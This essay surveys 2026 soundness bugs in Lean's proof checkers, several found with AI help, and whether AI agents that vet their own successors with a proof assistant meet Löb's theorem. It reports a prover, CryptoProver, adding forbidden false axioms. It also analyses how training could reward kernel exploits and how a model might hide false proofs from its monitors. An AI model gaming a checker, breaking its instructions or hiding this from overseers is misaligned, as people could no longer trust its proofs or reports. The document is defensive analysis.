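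These methods examine statements that somebody has written. None of them would have found the crash in lean-zip's archive parser, because nobody had written one about the parser. The agent found the crash by running the whole program on bad input.

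## 2026: faults found in the proof checkers

Even when a formal statement is right, a faulty checker may accept an invalid proof of it. Such a fault is called a soundness bug. A single one usually lets someone "prove" any statement, because anything follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed at least seven soundness bugs between 22 July and 21 August 2026. People had found several of them with the help of AI.

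### What a Lean user has to trust

A proof passes through a series of programs and files on its way to a final verdict, and something can go wrong at each stage:

| Layer | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Source files | Lean runs code in them while reading them, and this code can change what a theorem appears to say or tamper with other files. |
| Build files | Lean loads these stored results into memory without checking their format, so a malformed one can mislead it. |
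| Kernel | It may leave out a check or carry one out wrongly. |
| Exported proof | It can't run code, but the program that writes or reads it may have a fault. |
| Comparator | It may match the statements wrongly, or a submission may escape from its sandbox. |
| Independent checker | It may have faults of its own or share the kernel's. |
| Compiler | Compiled code may give a different answer from Lean's logic. This matters only for proofs that rely on compiled calculations. |
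| Runtime, operating system and hardware | Corrupted memory or faulty arithmetic may change the verdict. |

Stricter checks remove some of these layers from the trusted base. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends running lean4checker after listing a theorem's axioms and before running Comparator. Lean4checker reruns the kernel on the proofs in the build files, which exposes code that added a theorem to Lean's records without any check. However, it assumes that the build files are well formed, and a determined attacker could supply malformed ones.

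Comparator checks submitted proofs for users who expect an attack. In May 2025, Rute (2025) pointed out that the two existing tools for judging submitted proofs had no official support and might rely on buggy components, and asked Lean's developers for an official one. They later built Comparator for a series of AI mathematics competitions. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool checks that the submitted theorem matches the trusted statement, that every definition behind the statement is the same in both versions, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It always runs the submission through Lean's kernel, but users who also want the independent checker nanoda have to install and enable it.

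Comparator's guarantee holds only if the user has not compiled the submission beforehand, because the submission's code could have altered the trusted statement. It also requires Lean's kernel to be correct or, if nanoda checks the proof as well, at least one of the two checkers to be correct.

Comparator also can't check whether an answer is useful when the trusted file leaves it blank for the submission to fill in. Suppose the blank should be filled with "true" or "false", depending on whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. A submission could instead fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis holds exactly when it holds. Comparator would accept this useless answer. According to its documentation, users should therefore have a person or another program check whatever a submission fills in.

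### The first attacks

On 4 January 2026, James Hanson used Lean's discussion forum to post a few lines of Lean that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem (Hanson, 2026, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*). The code gave the kernel a malformed number that its fast built-in arithmetic could not handle properly. The list of axioms looked normal, and both lean4checker and SafeVerify, an unofficial checking tool, accepted the proof.

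Comparator rejected the proof. Exporting the proof as text turned the malformed number into an ordinary one, and the proof no longer worked for that number. SafeVerify's author repaired the tool in less than six hours.

One of Lean's developers replied that everyday Lean is designed for well-meaning users, which makes it faster. He thought its weaknesses against malicious users were systemic and probably very hard to fix, which is why separate checkers exist. Another user wondered why anyone except AI companies should care if people cheat a proof checker. He was more worried about his own computer, because reading someone's proof interactively means running their code.

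By March, people were using AI to look for faults. Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Rocq, Lean and Lean's independent checkers. In July, Patrick Hulin found a fault in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel was supposed to reject any declaration containing a leftover variable with no definite meaning, but it did not check one kind of declaration for them. Lean's developers added the missing check on 22 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) plays down the danger, because an attack required malicious code running in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The fault did not affect Comparator.

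### The false disproof of Collatz

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry` and relied on no axioms, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports that an attacker could exploit the kernel fault behind it even when the user ran Comparator.

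The fault concerned types defined in terms of other types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a definition by generating a simpler auxiliary one. The auxiliary definition could omit parts of the original, and the kernel never checked those parts. Lean's normal route for definitions would have caught the problem, but code in a Lean file can send a definition straight to the kernel.

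On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a small proof of a contradiction and reported the fault. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later, according to the project's postmortem, quoted on skybrian-links.exe.xyz. The fix made the kernel check the parts it had previously skipped.

nanoda did check those parts, but it had an unrelated fault, which its developer had fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's file exploited both faults in a single proof. This undermines a common argument for using two checkers. The Lean manual listed, among its remaining assumptions, that no bug affects all the checkers at once. Kumar didn't need a bug like that, because a different bug in each checker was enough. The condition in Comparator's own documentation, that at least one checker must be correct, is the right one, and it failed for anyone who had not updated nanoda.

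Lean4Lean, the checker written in Lean, had the same fault as the kernel because its code for these types was translated from the kernel's. A checker in another language therefore gives less protection if its programmers copied the original design.

It is unclear how the AI came to combine the two faults. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had become good enough to find such bugs.

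Brossard (2026), a security researcher, then warned a security mailing list about the fault on 2 August. His message, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, included his own proof that 0 = 1. He noted that certification schemes for aircraft software and cryptographic hardware can accept formal proofs as evidence, and that anyone who had used Lean for this would need to recheck the proofs with a repaired kernel. Lean had no published security policy and had not enabled private reporting of vulnerabilities on GitHub. On 20 August the US government's vulnerability database, NVD, added an entry for the fault, *CVE-2026-72844 Detail*, with a severity of 6.8 out of 10.

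### Faults above and below the kernel

The Collatz affair led to a wider examination of the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists 12 fixes and improvements, five of which repaired soundness bugs, including the two from July. Kumar's bug and another, which involved deciding whether a type counts as a proposition, could make Comparator accept an invalid proof if it used only Lean's kernel.

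OpenAI's Daniel Selsam reported another kernel fault, which he had found with the company's internal models. The kernel often checks whether two expressions are equal by definition. This check sometimes misses a real equality, so it may match A with B and B with C but fail to match A with C. To save time, the kernel stored successful comparisons and combined them, so its result for A and C could depend on what it had compared earlier.

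Whether the kernel used this store also depended on hashes, short numbers computed from expressions to speed up comparisons. If two different expressions had the same hash, the kernel could treat them as equal at one stage of processing a definition and as different at another. The two halves of the definition then did not match, which led to a contradiction. *Test "rec-missing-ih"* on Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs many checkers on the same proofs, shows that the fault was already present in Lean 4.28.0.

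An OpenAI agent built two attacks on this fault, and nanoda caught both, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026). The developers replaced the store with one that records only the exact pairs the kernel has compared. The same release fixed another mistake in recognising propositions, and this time nanoda accepted the bogus proof too. The developers believed that Lean4Lean did not have this fault. Up-to-date nanoda could catch the Collatz attack when Lean4Lean could not, but here the reverse was apparently true, which is a good reason to use more than two checkers.

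Two other repairs were to software that the kernel depends on. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make this count overflow, corrupt the kernel's memory and perhaps obtain a proof of a contradiction. Some Linux releases of Lean also used an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, and that version gave wrong results in rare cases. A correct kernel could not have protected users from either problem, but a checker that did not use the faulty component could have.

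In September, the security company Trail of Bits announced a fault in Lean's compiled-code layer. Its researchers found it while testing a new code-review method with GPT-5.6. For one unusual operation on text, the compiled code gave a different answer from Lean's logic. The researchers used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and the editor displayed blue check marks for the proof.

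This proof could be detected from its list of axioms, which included an extra one for the compiled calculation. Comparator would also have rejected it unless someone had added that axiom to the permitted list. Trail of Bits acknowledge that Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report. The developers fixed the difference between the two answers within five days.

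### More checkers or a smaller kernel

After the Collatz attack, de Moura predicted, in a comment Brossard quotes, "This is going to keep happening." He thinks AI is very good at exploiting soundness bugs in kernels, but he argues that public attacks and a variety of kernels make Lean more trustworthy. Once someone publishes a fault, developers can repair it and test every other checker for the same mistake. They can also rerun old proofs through the repaired checkers, so a newly discovered fault need not leave earlier theorems in doubt for long.

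The variety of checkers has grown. By late November, Lean Kernel Arena listed 36, some of them variants of one another, in languages including COBOL and TeX. It tested them on 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers accepted at least one, and the other 27 accepted none, though some of these did not return a verdict on every proof. Programmers can correct their checkers to pass these tests, so a perfect score is only weak evidence that a checker has no undiscovered faults. Running a second checker can add little time, since the fastest needed about a minute of processor time for all of Mathlib, compared with 34 minutes for Lean's own kernel.

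Each additional checker also helps less if some faults are common to all of them. Let s be the probability that an attacker finds a shared fault, and p the probability that she finds a separate fault in any particular checker. If the separate faults are independent and she can combine them in one proof, as Kumar did, her chance of fooling k checkers is:

```
s + (1 − s) × pᵏ
```

If s is 2 percent and p is 10 percent, both hypothetical values, she fools one checker 11.8 percent of the time, two checkers 3.0 percent of the time, and three checkers 2.1 percent of the time. A fourth checker would make almost no difference. To lower the rate much further, people would have to reduce the shared faults, for instance by writing checkers with different designs.

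Lawrence Paulson, the computer scientist who created Isabelle, raised a more basic question in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. People have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and he allowed that someone might discover a monstrous new one tomorrow. But Isabelle does much less inside its kernel. For example, ordinary code outside the kernel builds types such as trees from simpler components, and a mistake in that code normally produces an error message rather than a false theorem.

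Lean's history is a reason to take Paulson's question seriously. According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. To improve performance, Lean 4's developers added built-in arithmetic on large numbers, direct support for nested types such as trees, and a faster way to extract a component from a structure. Hanson's attack used the arithmetic, Kumar's used the nested types, and the bogus proof that both the kernel and nanoda accepted in August depended on extracting a component. Lean 3's clean record may be partly luck, because nobody was searching it for bugs with the AI models of 2026, but the faults in the added features seem too many to be a coincidence.

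Lean's developers have started exploring a simpler design as an extra check. Breitner's lean-inductive-models, which re-expresses complicated types in simpler terms, caught both of the OpenAI agent's attacks. In the Arena's November results, it took only 7 percent longer than Lean's kernel to check Mathlib. This suggests that running the extra check could give people some of the benefit of a smaller kernel without rebuilding Lean.

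### What a model learns from a faulty checker

Soundness bugs are a particular concern when developers use Lean to train AI, because an invalid proof that Lean accepts earns the same reward as a valid one.

Suppose a model finds valid proofs for 30 percent of its training statements, and one attempt in a million happens to exploit a soundness bug. In 80 million attempts, it would exploit the bug about 80 times. Training would strongly favour even this rare exploit, because it works on any statement and so earns the reward every time, while attempts without it earn the reward 30 percent of the time. The exploit would also be the only way to earn a reward on a false statement.

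An early version of CryptoProver, the system that verified Signal's cryptographic library, has already cheated in a related way by adding false axioms, even though its instructions forbade new ones. Automatic checks can catch an extra axiom fairly easily, but a kernel exploit may not show up in the list of axioms.

Developers have several ways to make this less likely. They can restrict a prover to ordinary tactics, since the January and July attacks required the freedom to run code inside Lean, which coding agents usually have. They can also export every proof and run it through several checkers before giving a reward. They can mix in statements they know to be false, since a model that "proves" one of these has found a fault. AlphaProof's practice of trying both to prove and to disprove statements could serve the same purpose, because succeeding at both would also reveal a fault.

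If these precautions failed, the harm could go beyond some false theorems. A model that learned to get false proofs past the checker, and to hide this from the people or programs monitoring it, might become better at deceiving people generally. Some companies promote formal proof as a way to make AI more reliable, so this would be an unfortunate result of training on it.

### A $256 bet

In September 2026, a formal-methods researcher and a Lean metaprogrammer (someone who writes code that extends Lean) bet $256 on whether an AI-written proof would fool experts within a year. The proof must pass Comparator and attract discussion from at least two experienced Lean programmers, for example because it claims a significant result. They must then take at least 48 hours to discover its flaw, which could be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the theorem's statement. The loser will pay the winner's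 chosen charity.

Gopinathan reported the kernel fault behind the Collatz file three days after its publication, but the researcher doesn't think such a case would be enough. Anyone who reviewed the file, including Claude, could tell it was cheating. Kumar had a reason to make his point openly, since his company uses Candle, a checker he helped write that comes with a proof that it is correct.

The researcher is betting that a better-hidden case will appear. Companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, and in his view reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. He is unsure whether OpenAI deliberately searched for all the bugs it reported or found some because a model was cheating. His background in computer security makes him wary of any claim that a system is safe. Attackers have exploited even the physics of memory chips, and he can imagine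 an innocent-looking tactic that corrupts memory in an equally unexpected way.

The metaprogrammer agrees that more soundness bugs will turn up and that models will exploit them, but he expects people to notice in time. An exploit that gets past the kernel may still look wrong when someone examines it another way. For example, if you write out the faulty definition from the Collatz file as ordinary Lean code and read it back in, you get an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Most ways of interfering with Lean also require distinctive commands, which people can often find with a text search. An exported proof contains no code that can run, so experts can safely examine it with as many tools as they like.

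These are good reasons to think experts could expose a bad proof, but only if they first suspected it. The metaprogrammer himself worries about a small exploit inside an enormous file, since AI can now produce 100 million lines of code. People can automate much of the search, but they need to know roughly what to look for, and the faults of July and August were new. However, a false claim about a famous problem would attract the scrutiny he is relying on. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann hypothesis proof within a day.

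The bet also covers subtle mistakes in the theorem statement, which the metaprogrammer admits he considered less thoroughly. His methods for exposing a kernel exploit would be little help in detecting a sound proof of the wrong theorem, so such a mistake may be the researcher's best chance of winning.

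## Whether an AI that vets its successors with a proof assistant meets Löb's theorem

Suppose an AI agent used Lean to decide which new versions of itself to run. Even if Lean's developers had fixed every fault in its checkers, Löb's theorem might stop the agent from approving a good version, depending on what the agent has to prove.

Suppose an agent runs a company's servers and writes its own updates. It contains a language model, but ordinary code carries out the model's requests, so people can prove that the agent has some properties whatever the model requests. One is memory safety, which here means that a program never reads or writes outside its own memory.

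### When people run the checker

In the simplest arrangement, the agent writes an update and a Lean proof that the update is memory-safe. The company's engineers run Lean and install the update if Lean accepts the proof. The 2026 proofs about Signal and CompCert worked in much the same way.

The engineers assume that Lean's logic proves only true statements, partly because mathematicians have studied similar axioms for years. They do not need to prove this assumption in Lean, so Löb's theorem does not affect them.

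### When the agent checks a fixed property

Now suppose the agent runs Lean itself and launches an update B only if Lean accepts a proof that B is memory-safe. The agent relies on Lean as much as the engineers did, but Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here because the agent already has the proof. If it reasons in Lean's logic, which we can call L, it can repeat the steps of that proof and conclude that B is memory-safe. The theorem causes trouble only when an agent must accept the conclusions of proofs it has not seen.

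The protection is limited because memory safety does not cover the programs that B launches. B could be memory-safe and still install its own update without any check. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, discuss a simple remedy, using the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. Before replacing itself, the system requires a proof that the new version will leave the file alone until it is replaced in turn. It also checks that the new version's replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, is either identical to its own or missing.

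Comparing two pieces of text requires no reasoning about future proofs. People who want to verify the whole line of versions still have to establish that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of those proofs are true, but they only have to do this once. But the system can never improve its own checker, even to fix a bug like the ones people found in Lean in 2026.

### When a safe program must launch only safe programs

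To allow such improvements, the agent could drop the text comparison and require a proof that also covers later versions. Let OK(X) mean that program X is memory-safe. The new requirement is:

```
Safe(X):  OK(X), and Safe(Y) for every program Y that X launches
```

This definition is circular, but we can restate it without the circularity. X is safe if every program in every finite chain of launches that starts with X is memory-safe.

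Suppose agent A is considering an update B that follows the same rule as A. B will launch any program Y for which it receives a proof of Safe(Y) that Lean accepts. As before, □P means that there is a proof of P, this time in L. A's argument goes like this:

```
1.  L proves:  OK(B)
2.  L proves:  if B launches Y, then □Safe(Y)
3.  A needs:   if B launches Y, then Safe(Y)

missing step:  □Safe(Y) → Safe(Y), for every Y
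```

A can establish line 2 by reading B's code. The missing step is "if the checker accepts it, it is true", which is an instance of the reflection schema.

A cleverer argument cannot avoid this step. Let Bad be a program that plainly writes outside its own memory, so L proves that Safe(Bad) is false. B would launch Bad if given a proof of Safe(Bad), so if L proved Safe(B), it would also prove □Safe(Bad) → Safe(Bad). By Löb's theorem, L would then prove Safe(Bad), which would make L inconsistent. If L is consistent, no proof of Safe(B) exists, and A has to reject B, although B is safe if L's theorems are true. For the same reason, A would have to reject even an exact copy of itself.

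The limited memory of real computers offers a way out in principle. If B can read only proof files up to a certain size, L can prove that every proof B might accept has a true conclusion. The obvious method is to go through all the possible files and repeat the reasoning in each valid one. But there are so many possible files, even at one kilobyte, that the resulting proof would be far too long for a checker with the same size limit.

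### Proving only that later launches will be checked

A could instead try to prove that B will check its successors, without proving that they will be safe. But if B checks them only for memory safety, it might launch a memory-safe program that checks nothing. B therefore also has to check that each new version will hold its own successors to the same requirement.

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, shows how to do this, crediting the idea to a commenter called Giles 13 years earlier. In his toy problem, a program has to answer two questions: whether it wants some chocolate, and whether it accepts another program as its successor. It should accept a wide range of successors, but every program in the chain must go on accepting the chocolate. With memory safety in place of chocolate, his requirement is:

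```
Gated(X):  OK(X), and □Gated(Y) for every program Y that X launches
```

Gated differs from Safe only by the box, which means that X may launch a program only if there is a proof that the program is Gated. This definition is also circular, but Gödel's technique for self-reference makes it legitimate because Gated refers to itself only inside a statement about provability.

Suppose B launches a program Y only after Lean accepts a proof of Gated(Y). From B's code, L proves that if B launches Y, then □Gated(Y). Together with OK(B), this is all that Gated(B) requires, so A can approve B without the missing step. B can approve a copy of itself in the same way, and so on for any number of generations.

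However, A learns less about each later generation. If B launches C and C launches D, A can establish the following:

```
OK(B)        □OK(C)        □□OK(D)
```

A can conclude that B is memory-safe because it has a proof. For C, it can conclude only that a proof exists, and for D, only that L proves that a proof exists. A would need the reflection schema to remove any of the boxes. Someone outside who trusts L can remove them all and conclude that every program in the chain is memory-safe. Payor notes that the new requirement implies the original kind of safety only if we assume that the proofs are sound.

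If L were inconsistent, it would prove Gated(Y) for every Y, so B could launch Bad and still satisfy its own requirement. A proves that the checks will continue along the chain, but this keeps the programs safe only if L is sound. That may be enough for the engineers, who already trusted L when they ran the checker themselves. They can conclude that the chain is safe, even though none of the agents in it can.

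Payor's agent still rejects some good successors. Suppose B' launches Y after finding a proof that a proof of Gated(Y) exists, without finding the second proof itself. To approve B', A would need this:

```
□□Gated(Y) → □Gated(Y)
```

This is another instance of the reflection schema, applied to the statement □Gated(Y). Payor acknowledges that his solution does not give the agent general trust in its own theory, and he calls it brittle. It works because he could add a layer of proof just before the successor searches for its own proofs.

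The method also brings back the procrastination paradox for goals that a program can leave to its successors. Suppose we require that X either presses the button or launches some Y with a proof that Y meets this same requirement. Let X be a program that only launches a copy of itself. X meets the requirement if there is a proof that it does. L can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem L also proves that X meets the requirement. A would approve X, although neither X nor any of its copies ever presses the button.

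Trusting L does not help, because X meets the requirement as written. Memory safety avoids the problem because every program in the chain must itself be memory-safe.

### What a verified checker proves

Line 2 of A's argument assumed that Lean accepts only valid proofs. This is a different claim from saying that valid proofs have true conclusions:

```
the checker accepts a proof of P  →  □P     the program implements the logic
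□P  →  P                                    the logic is sound
```

Either claim can be false while the other is true. Lean accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 because its kernel implemented the logic incorrectly. If someone adds a false axiom, a checker that implements the logic correctly can still accept a proof that 2 = 5.

Löb's theorem restricts only the second claim. The first is an ordinary statement about a program, and L can prove it even about L's own checker. More efficient proof search therefore makes it easier for an AI to verify that its checker works properly, but it doesn't help the AI prove that L is sound.

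A project on higher-order logic (HOL), the basis of a family of proof assistants, dealt with both claims. Ramana Kumar, who later published the Collatz "disproof", led the project. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, by Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach, gives its nickname as Candle. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues described HOL inside the proof assistant HOL4, which uses the same logic. They proved that HOL's rules lead only to true statements, and that a kernel written in the programming language CakeML follows those rules.

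HOL cannot prove itself sound, so the soundness theorem assumes, according to Fallenstein and Kumar, that there is a collection large enough to serve as a universe of sets, in which the usual operations of set theory work. HOL cannot prove that such a collection exists unless HOL is inconsistent. A user of Candle therefore has to accept an assumption stronger than HOL to conclude that HOL is sound.

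Milawa, another proof assistant, lets users replace its whole checker if they first prove that the old checker could have proved everything the new one can. They don't have to prove that either checker proves only true statements. The new checker may take larger steps and run faster, but it cannot prove anything new. A 2014 paper by Myreen and Davis, which Fallenstein and Kumar cite, proves Milawa sound down to its machine code. The soundness proof also had to use assumptions that Milawa's own logic cannot prove, if that logic is consistent.

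Payor's agent could accept a new checker using Milawa's test, which requires a proof in L that the old checker could have proved whatever the new one accepts. A successor that uses the new checker would then still launch Y only when □Gated(Y). But a checker with stronger axioms would fail this test, because it can prove more than the old one. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest instead requiring a proof that the new checker accepts only true statements. This would allow additions to the logic, but the proof would need stronger assumptions too.

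Lean has a similar project in Lean4Lean, the checker written in Lean. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* reports that the project includes some theory about Lean's logic as well as the program. Such work can aim to prove that the checker follows Lean's rules, but it cannot prove from Lean's own axioms that those rules are sound, unless Lean is inconsistent. In the Arena's tests, the program rejected all 97 invalid proofs but also seven of the 150 valid ones. An agent that used it might therefore reject a good update, but this kind of error would not make it launch a bad one.

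### Trusting many updates in HOL

Fallenstein, who had worked on the Löbian obstacle at MIRI, wanted to see how the ideas would work in a real proof assistant. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that few people had tried to model a verification system inside itself, and that theory alone might give researchers a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties are.

Fallenstein and Kumar used one copy of HOL, the outer one, to reason about proofs in a second, inner copy. They wanted theorems of the form "if inner HOL proves P, then P". Candle's soundness theorem instead establishes that if inner HOL proves P, then the encoded version of P is true under every interpretation that satisfies the axioms. They therefore built an interpretation in which the encoded symbols have the same meanings as the originals, so that the encoded version is true exactly when P is.

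Their software does this automatically for almost any statement. In one example, it shows that if inner HOL proves that 0 does not come directly after any natural number, then 0 really does not. It can also produce such a theorem for a false statement, which shows that inner HOL does not prove that statement.

These theorems assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, the same kind of very large infinite set that appeared in MIRI's descending chain of theories. Proofs in inner HOL cannot use this assumption. If they are allowed to assume n such cardinals, one inside another, outer HOL must assume n + 1 to justify trusting them. An extension of Nuprl, another proof assistant, had a similar restriction. It let users infer P from "P is provable", but only if any use of the rule within that proof was at a lower level.

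This looks like the descending chain again. Fallenstein and Kumar avoided it by using a technique called model polymorphism, which counts updates and cardinals together. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v of the operating system, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let C(t) mean that there are t nested cardinals. The system installs v only if it has a proof of this:

```
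for every t:   C(t) → Safe(t, v)
```

Their reflection theorem then gives a slightly weaker conclusion in outer HOL:

```
for every t:   C(t + 1) → Safe(t, v)
```

Trusting the proof requires one extra cardinal, but installing v also uses up one update. If the present system behaves safely until it installs a new version, and every version it can install is safe for t updates, then the present system is safe for t + 1. So C(t + 1) implies that the present system is safe for t + 1 updates, which has the same form as the statement the system requires of v. Each version can therefore keep the same logic and the same requirement, even if it changes the replacement mechanism. The parameter K in Fallenstein's earlier parametric polymorphism worked in much the same way.

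For example, to conclude that the system is safe for ten updates, someone must assume ten nested cardinals. To cover any number of updates, she must assume every finite number of nested cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this is possible if a still larger kind, called a Mahlo cardinal, exists, which set theorists assume fairly often. HOL cannot prove that one exists, so the final assurance again comes from someone outside the system.

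Fallenstein and Kumar automated the logical part but did not build the operating system. According to MIRI, the most important difficulty not obvious from earlier theory came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one statement apply to many types. Fallenstein and Kumar planned to build toy agents in HOL next.

### Whether an agent can simply trust its logic

One writer on LessWrong argued that the obstacle disappears once we recognise that every reasoner already trusts its own logic. An agent that acts on proofs in a logic L treats them as reliable although it cannot prove in L that they are, just as people rely on their own reasoning without first proving it sound. This trust is a belief about how L relates to the world, rather than a theorem of L. The writer concluded that the agent should trust any proof in L, including one found by a more powerful agent.

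Abram Demski, who works on tiling, asked how an agent with this belief would behave differently. If we add "L is sound" to L as an axiom, we get a stronger theory, L′. An agent that uses L′ can approve agents that use L, but not agents that use L′, so it still can't approve a copy of itself. If we instead add an axiom that L and the axiom itself are sound together, the resulting theory is inconsistent. If the belief stays outside the agent's reasoning and changes nothing, the agent will still reject B.

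The writer replied that A only needs to trust B's proofs, and that making sure B acts as promised is a separate problem. Demski thought this left out the main difficulty, getting A to hand over an important task. The writer also objected to any definition of trust under which a reasonable agent fails to trust itself. Demski takes trusting another agent to mean being willing to rely on it, and so blames an agent's failure to trust itself on the agent's design rather than on the definition.

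Demski's argument is stronger. An agent can use a proof it has already received, as with memory safety, but A has to decide about B before B's proofs exist. A's rule requires a theorem, so A cannot satisfy it with a belief that never appears in one.

The writer's idea is more useful as advice on how to design the rule. Payor's agent launches a program once it has proved that the program is Gated, without having to prove that all later programs will be safe. Its designers can choose this rule because they believe L is sound, and the agent then relies on L's soundness without having to prove it.

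Demski also considered agents that use formal logic as a tool but make their basic decisions another way, such as through reinforcement learning. He regarded this as a legitimate response, though it doesn't explain why logic alone is not enough. Current language-model agents fit this description because they can write Lean proofs but don't need one before they act. Löb's theorem therefore cannot prevent them from launching a successor, but this is not evidence that their judgments about successors are good.

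### Systems that change themselves

Some recent systems require evidence before changing themselves. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, revisits programming languages that let a program rewrite the interpreter running it. Researchers largely abandoned these languages because a program's meaning could change while it ran, which made programs very hard to reason about. Amin thinks language models make them practical again, because a model can propose each change with a proof for Lean to check.

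In her example, a change must preserve the result of every existing calculation. Lean accepts a proof of this for a change that lets a number at the start of an expression multiply the numbers after it, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24 while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. A change that doubled every numerical result would have no such proof, so the system would refuse it. Each interpreter is run by another one at the level above. A program can change the rule for accepting changes, but only if the level above accepts the change.

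This resembles an agent that vets its own successors, since the rule for accepting changes can itself change. But each proof covers one change and what it preserves, so nobody has to prove that all the changes accepted later will be good. Lean's kernel also stays outside the tower, where people can trust it as they normally do. Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection as an open question.

Another of her programs, *climber*, comes closer to reflection. It is listed in Reservoir, Lean's package index. In *climber*, a language model proposes new axioms for a small logical theory, and each proposal needs a Lean proof that the new axioms are true under their intended meaning. In a prepared example, the new axioms are the reflection schema for the original theory, and the extended theory can then prove the original one consistent.

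Lean can justify this step because it proves the original theory sound from outside. Adding reflection for the extended theory would need another soundness proof in Lean, and the program does not yet do this. The original theory is also so simple that it has a symbol for provability but no rules for using it, so its failure to prove its own consistency is not an example of Gödel's theorem. If the theory were Lean's own logic, Lean could not prove it sound.

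*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an agent that uses statistical evidence to vet changes to itself. Its underlying model stays fixed. The agent can alter only a small component that steers the model and the software around it, and each alteration must pass a test that uses up part of a fixed allowance for error. A reader of Payor's post had suggested a similar use of probabilities. For instance, if the chance of a first failure is at most 1 percent at the first change, 0.5 percent at the second, 0.25 percent at the third and so on, the total never exceeds 2 percent. Payor agreed that realistic systems might need probabilities, but asked what reason an agent would have to trust them.

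None of these three systems meets the Löbian obstacle, because none has to prove that every successor its own checker might later approve is safe. The agents that verified Signal and CompCert do not meet it either, because people decided what to do with their proofs. A future system would meet it if it could replace its own launch rule and had to prove in its own logic that everything the new rule would ever approve was safe.

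Developers can avoid building such a system by keeping the checker fixed or by approving changes to it themselves. The system may lose little ability as a result. Fallenstein and Kumar cite a 1995 review by John Harrison of a related technique, which uses proofs about proof methods to justify faster ones. Harrison found no evidence that the technique had ever made a new kind of proof feasible, though it could save a lot of time. It was later instrumental in verifying the four-colour theorem, so his conclusion may be too pessimistic. An agent can still make any improvement to its proof search without changing its checker.
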